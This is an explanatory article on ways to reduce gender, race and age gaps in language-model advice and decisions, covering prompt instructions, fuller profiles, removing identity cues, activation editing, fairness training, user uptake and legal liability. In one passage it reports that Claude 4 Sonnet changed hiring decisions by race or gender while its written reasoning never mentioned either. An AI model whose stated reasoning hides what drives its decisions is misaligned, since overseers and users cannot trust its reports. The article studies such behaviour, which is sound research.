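The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In an early test, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) had Anthropic's Claude 2.0 answer 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant someone a loan or a visa, where "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. Each question had 135 versions, one for each combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups.

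The researchers compared each group with a baseline of 60-year-old white men:

discrimination score = ln(odds of "yes" for the group) − ln(odds of "yes" for the baseline)

A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women over men but disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training against racism and sexism may have made the model too favourable to some groups. That would fit the result for age if the training rarely dealt with ageism, but they did not test this explanation. The pattern was similar when they rewrote the questions in the first person, which is the closest the study came to testing advice.

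They then added instructions to the end of the questions. Of two of the best, one stated that discrimination was illegal, and the other asked the model to decide as if someone had removed the personal details from the profile. With these, the average score was about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not simply started giving everyone the same answer.

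In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) later found that such instructions can fail in more realistic conditions. They had models screen CVs under four different instructions against bias. In a simple test, the instructions almost eliminated the gaps between groups. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and were generally smaller for gender than for race.

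Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 CVs, changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Neither study tested whether an instruction narrows gaps in advice. A user who writes "ignore the fact that I'm a woman" may also give the model a cue it didn't have. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to avoid bias can make them worse at recognising differences that matter.

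### Giving the model more relevant facts

Researchers have tested this remedy on advice. The gap in recommended shares shrank when Foltyn and Olsson described the investor more fully. The gap in Mahajan's Indian data was also smaller when the profile named a district, though the age difference between the profiles may explain the smaller gap.

Adding a fact to the prompt reduces the differences if it replaces something the model would otherwise infer from the user's identity. In the name audit by Salinas and colleagues, giving an estimated price for a bicycle reduced the differences because GPT-4 no longer had to infer its value. A description can instead lead the model to make new inferences. When the prompt described a house without giving its price, some of GPT-4's answers stated an assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

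Fuller requests can also improve the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues tried a structured request that set out the person's finances and asked for lifetime planning in the person's best interest. With this request, GPT-5.2's advice kept spending steadier from year to year and relied less on rules of thumb, although it still did little to rebalance portfolios. This does not show that a fuller request closes the gap between women and men.

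This remedy requires users to give up some privacy and to know which facts matter. Someone who knows little about investing may not think to mention how soon she will need the money, so it could help experienced investors most.

### Removing identity from the request or memory

A model can't respond to a cue that isn't in its input. Users can withhold cues by leaving out their name and gender, switching off memory or opening a temporary chat. Developers can keep names out of the input for all users.

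Other details may still reveal a user's gender or other traits. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, GPT-4 gave less risky investment advice to people in typically female jobs, although the requests never stated a gender. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs but added a college affiliation, some models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. Choukhmane and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the yearly gender gap in stock funds came from what people wrote, so removing the gender label would leave most of the gap.

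*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* tested merging answers to real questions about education, jobs, money and health. The researchers asked for one answer for a man and one for a woman, then had a model combine them. The merged answer contained more information than either original in 78% of cases. If a chatbot gave everyone the merged answer, women and men would see the same options, but each question would take several requests to the model. Merging works better for a list of possible jobs than for a salary figure, and more information doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

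#### When removing sex or age makes advice worse

In medicine, hiding a patient's sex can hide the patient's risk. Suppose that 3% of women and 0.2% of men with a certain symptom have a dangerous illness, and that a scan is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%. If equal numbers of women and men ask about the symptom, a model that doesn't know their sex can only use the average:

(3% + 0.2%) ÷ 2 = 1.6%

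It would not recommend a scan to anyone, so it would miss every woman with the illness. If it lowered the threshold to 1%, it would recommend scans for all the men too, although only one in 500 is ill. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever risk differs sharply by sex or age.

Removing age causes a similar problem in retirement advice, because older savers have fewer years of wages left to make up a loss. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old each have $200,000, and a model that doesn't know their ages tells both to hold 65% in shares. If shares fall by 40%, each loses $52,000, but the older saver may soon have to sell shares. A safer portfolio for both would protect the older saver, but the younger one would miss out on growth.

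Removing details selectively therefore makes sense. A question about retirement needs an age or a retirement date. Gender matters less, though women live longer on average and may need their savings to last longer. A question about salary needs neither age nor gender if the user describes her experience.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Instead of telling a model to ignore gender, researchers can make it harder for the model to use gender at all. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps:

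1. They recorded the model's average internal activity for texts about women and for texts about men.
2. They used the difference between the two averages to find a direction that represents gender.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. They moved the activity to that midpoint for every piece of text, in every layer of the model.

The last step is:

new activity = old activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

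They did the same for race. They found the directions using invented questions from Tamkin and colleagues, but the edit also worked on real CVs. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when the only clue to the candidate's race was a college.

The edit slightly reduced most models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
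|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

This is the most convincing remedy for hiring decisions, but the researchers did not test it on age or on advice. Users can't apply it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because it requires access to the model's internal activity. For medical questions, it could also have the same drawback as deleting the patient's sex.

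Neplenbroek and colleagues ran the closest test on advice. In over 77% of conversations, their edits restored the identity the user had stated, but the edits mostly failed to make a model assume nothing about the user. When the edits were too strong, the answers degraded until they contained only the name of the user's group.

Karvonen and Marks may have succeeded because they aimed for a midpoint between two groups, while Neplenbroek and colleagues aimed for a separate "no information" category. Or a yes-or-no decision may be easier to equalise than a written answer.

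### Further training

Developers could also train models to give women and men equivalent advice. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried this in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a small Llama model with one billion parameters and questions about jobs and investments from online forums. The model wrote several answers to the male and female versions of each question. The training rewarded informative answers whose information content was similar for both versions.

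The measure of information was entropy, which is higher when the symbols in a text are more varied. The average gap between answers to women and men fell from 0.06 to zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investments.

However, neither gap was statistically significant before the training. Of the 51 individual questions in the paper's results, three had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the training had little measurable bias to remove. Equal entropy would also not rule out steering.

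Prabhune and colleagues accept that some answers should differ, for example when medical advice depends on age or pregnancy. A developer who trains for consistency therefore has to decide which topics to include. Born and colleagues raise the possibility of using personalisation to counteract stereotypes. For instance, a chatbot might make a point of mentioning company shares to women. That could narrow pay gaps, but it would still treat users differently because of their gender.

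### Whether people act on the advice

A gap in advice affects someone's pay or savings only if the advice changes what they do. Psychologists often measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves toward it:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advice − first choice)

Suppose a candidate plans to ask for $110,000, a chatbot suggests $120,000, and she asks for $113,000. She has moved 30% of the way toward the suggestion, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.3. If women and men both gave the advice that weight, the average salary gap of $2,408 in the first experiment by Born and colleagues would lead to a gap of about $720 in what they asked for. If employers then met them halfway, the gap would shrink to $360.

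The true weight could be much higher or lower, and it could differ between women and men. Born and colleagues did not measure it, and they say that establishing the effects on careers requires evidence of how people behave over time.

The long-term financial figures also assume that people follow the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated their 4.1% wealth gap, and Foltyn and Olsson argue that small portfolio differences can affect wealth because the difference in returns persists.

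The Italian pension study by Curi and colleagues looked at real choices made by clients of human advisers. The gender gap in clients' plans shrank after the advisers learned of their bias, which suggests that advisers strongly influence what clients choose. But by then the researchers had told all the advisers about their bias, so there was no comparison group. Clients may also trust a chatbot less than a human adviser.

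Research on other topics also suggests that chatbots can influence people. Born and colleagues cite Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), who found that biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, and Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering AI made people less inclined to act in ways that benefit others. The second finding could matter for relationship advice, where models are often more lenient toward women. However, changes in attitudes or intentions may not lead to changes in salaries or portfolios.

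A direct test would randomly assign job candidates to receive the advice a model writes for women or the advice it writes for men, then record the pay they request and the pay they get. If the two groups' average requests were $720 apart, and individual requests had a standard deviation of $10,000, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

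### Who is responsible

Most discrimination laws were written with employers, lenders and shops in mind, and financial rules were written with human advisers in mind. The table shows in simplified form how the main rules might apply to a chatbot.

| Place | Discrimination | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal law bars sex discrimination in areas such as employment, credit and housing, but not in services generally | The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those who advise on securities as a business and for pay |
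| European Union | A 2004 directive bars sex discrimination in services open to the public; EU law on age discrimination mainly covers work | The rules known as MiFID II cover personal recommendations about particular investments |
| United Kingdom | The Equality Act 2010 bars discrimination by sex or age in services to the public, though providers can sometimes justify differences by age | The rules cover advice on the merits of buying or selling particular investments |

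US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and neither fits chatbot advice well. Salinas and colleagues explain that disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as sex, and intent is hard to establish for a model. Disparate impact means that a rule harms one group more without a sound reason, even if it never mentions the group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded more Black workers and the company could not show that it was relevant to the job. But US law bans disparate impact only in certain areas, and the employment rules mainly bind employers, not those who advise candidates.

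EU and UK laws on services look like a better fit, at least for sex discrimination. A woman would still have to show that she had received worse treatment, which is easier if the chatbot suggested a lower salary target than if it suggested a safer portfolio, which some investors would prefer. She would also need an audit to show what the chatbot tells men. The UK ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so it does not prevent separate rules for teenage users.

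In the EU and the UK, whether financial advice is regulated depends on how specific it is. A suggestion to hold 65% in shares may be too general to count, while a recommendation to buy a named fund is more likely to. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot still has its usual duties to them, but it is less clear what a company owes users who ask its general-purpose chatbot about their savings. The blog SmarterArticles reports that the UK's financial regulator found that many young investors think chatbot output is regulated.

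The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they do not clearly cover helping a candidate prepare for a negotiation. Companies can still be held responsible for what their chatbots write. Prabhune and colleagues cite a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, that found a company liable for a false statement generated by AI.

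Developers have published some tests of their own. OpenAI released the study by Eloundou and colleagues of how ChatGPT responds to users' names, and Anthropic released the one by Tamkin and colleagues, with its questions so that others can repeat it. But the first measured stereotypes and the second measured yes-or-no decisions, so neither shows how much less pay a chatbot is likely to suggest that a woman ask for than a man.

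Salinas and colleagues argue that audits like theirs are cheap enough to become routine before a model's release. They accept that some people may consider a particular difference justified, but think someone should weigh its benefits and drawbacks and deliberately decide whether to allow it. For career advice, Born and colleagues add that checking salaries is not enough, because a model could suggest the same salary to everyone and still rank parental leave higher for women.
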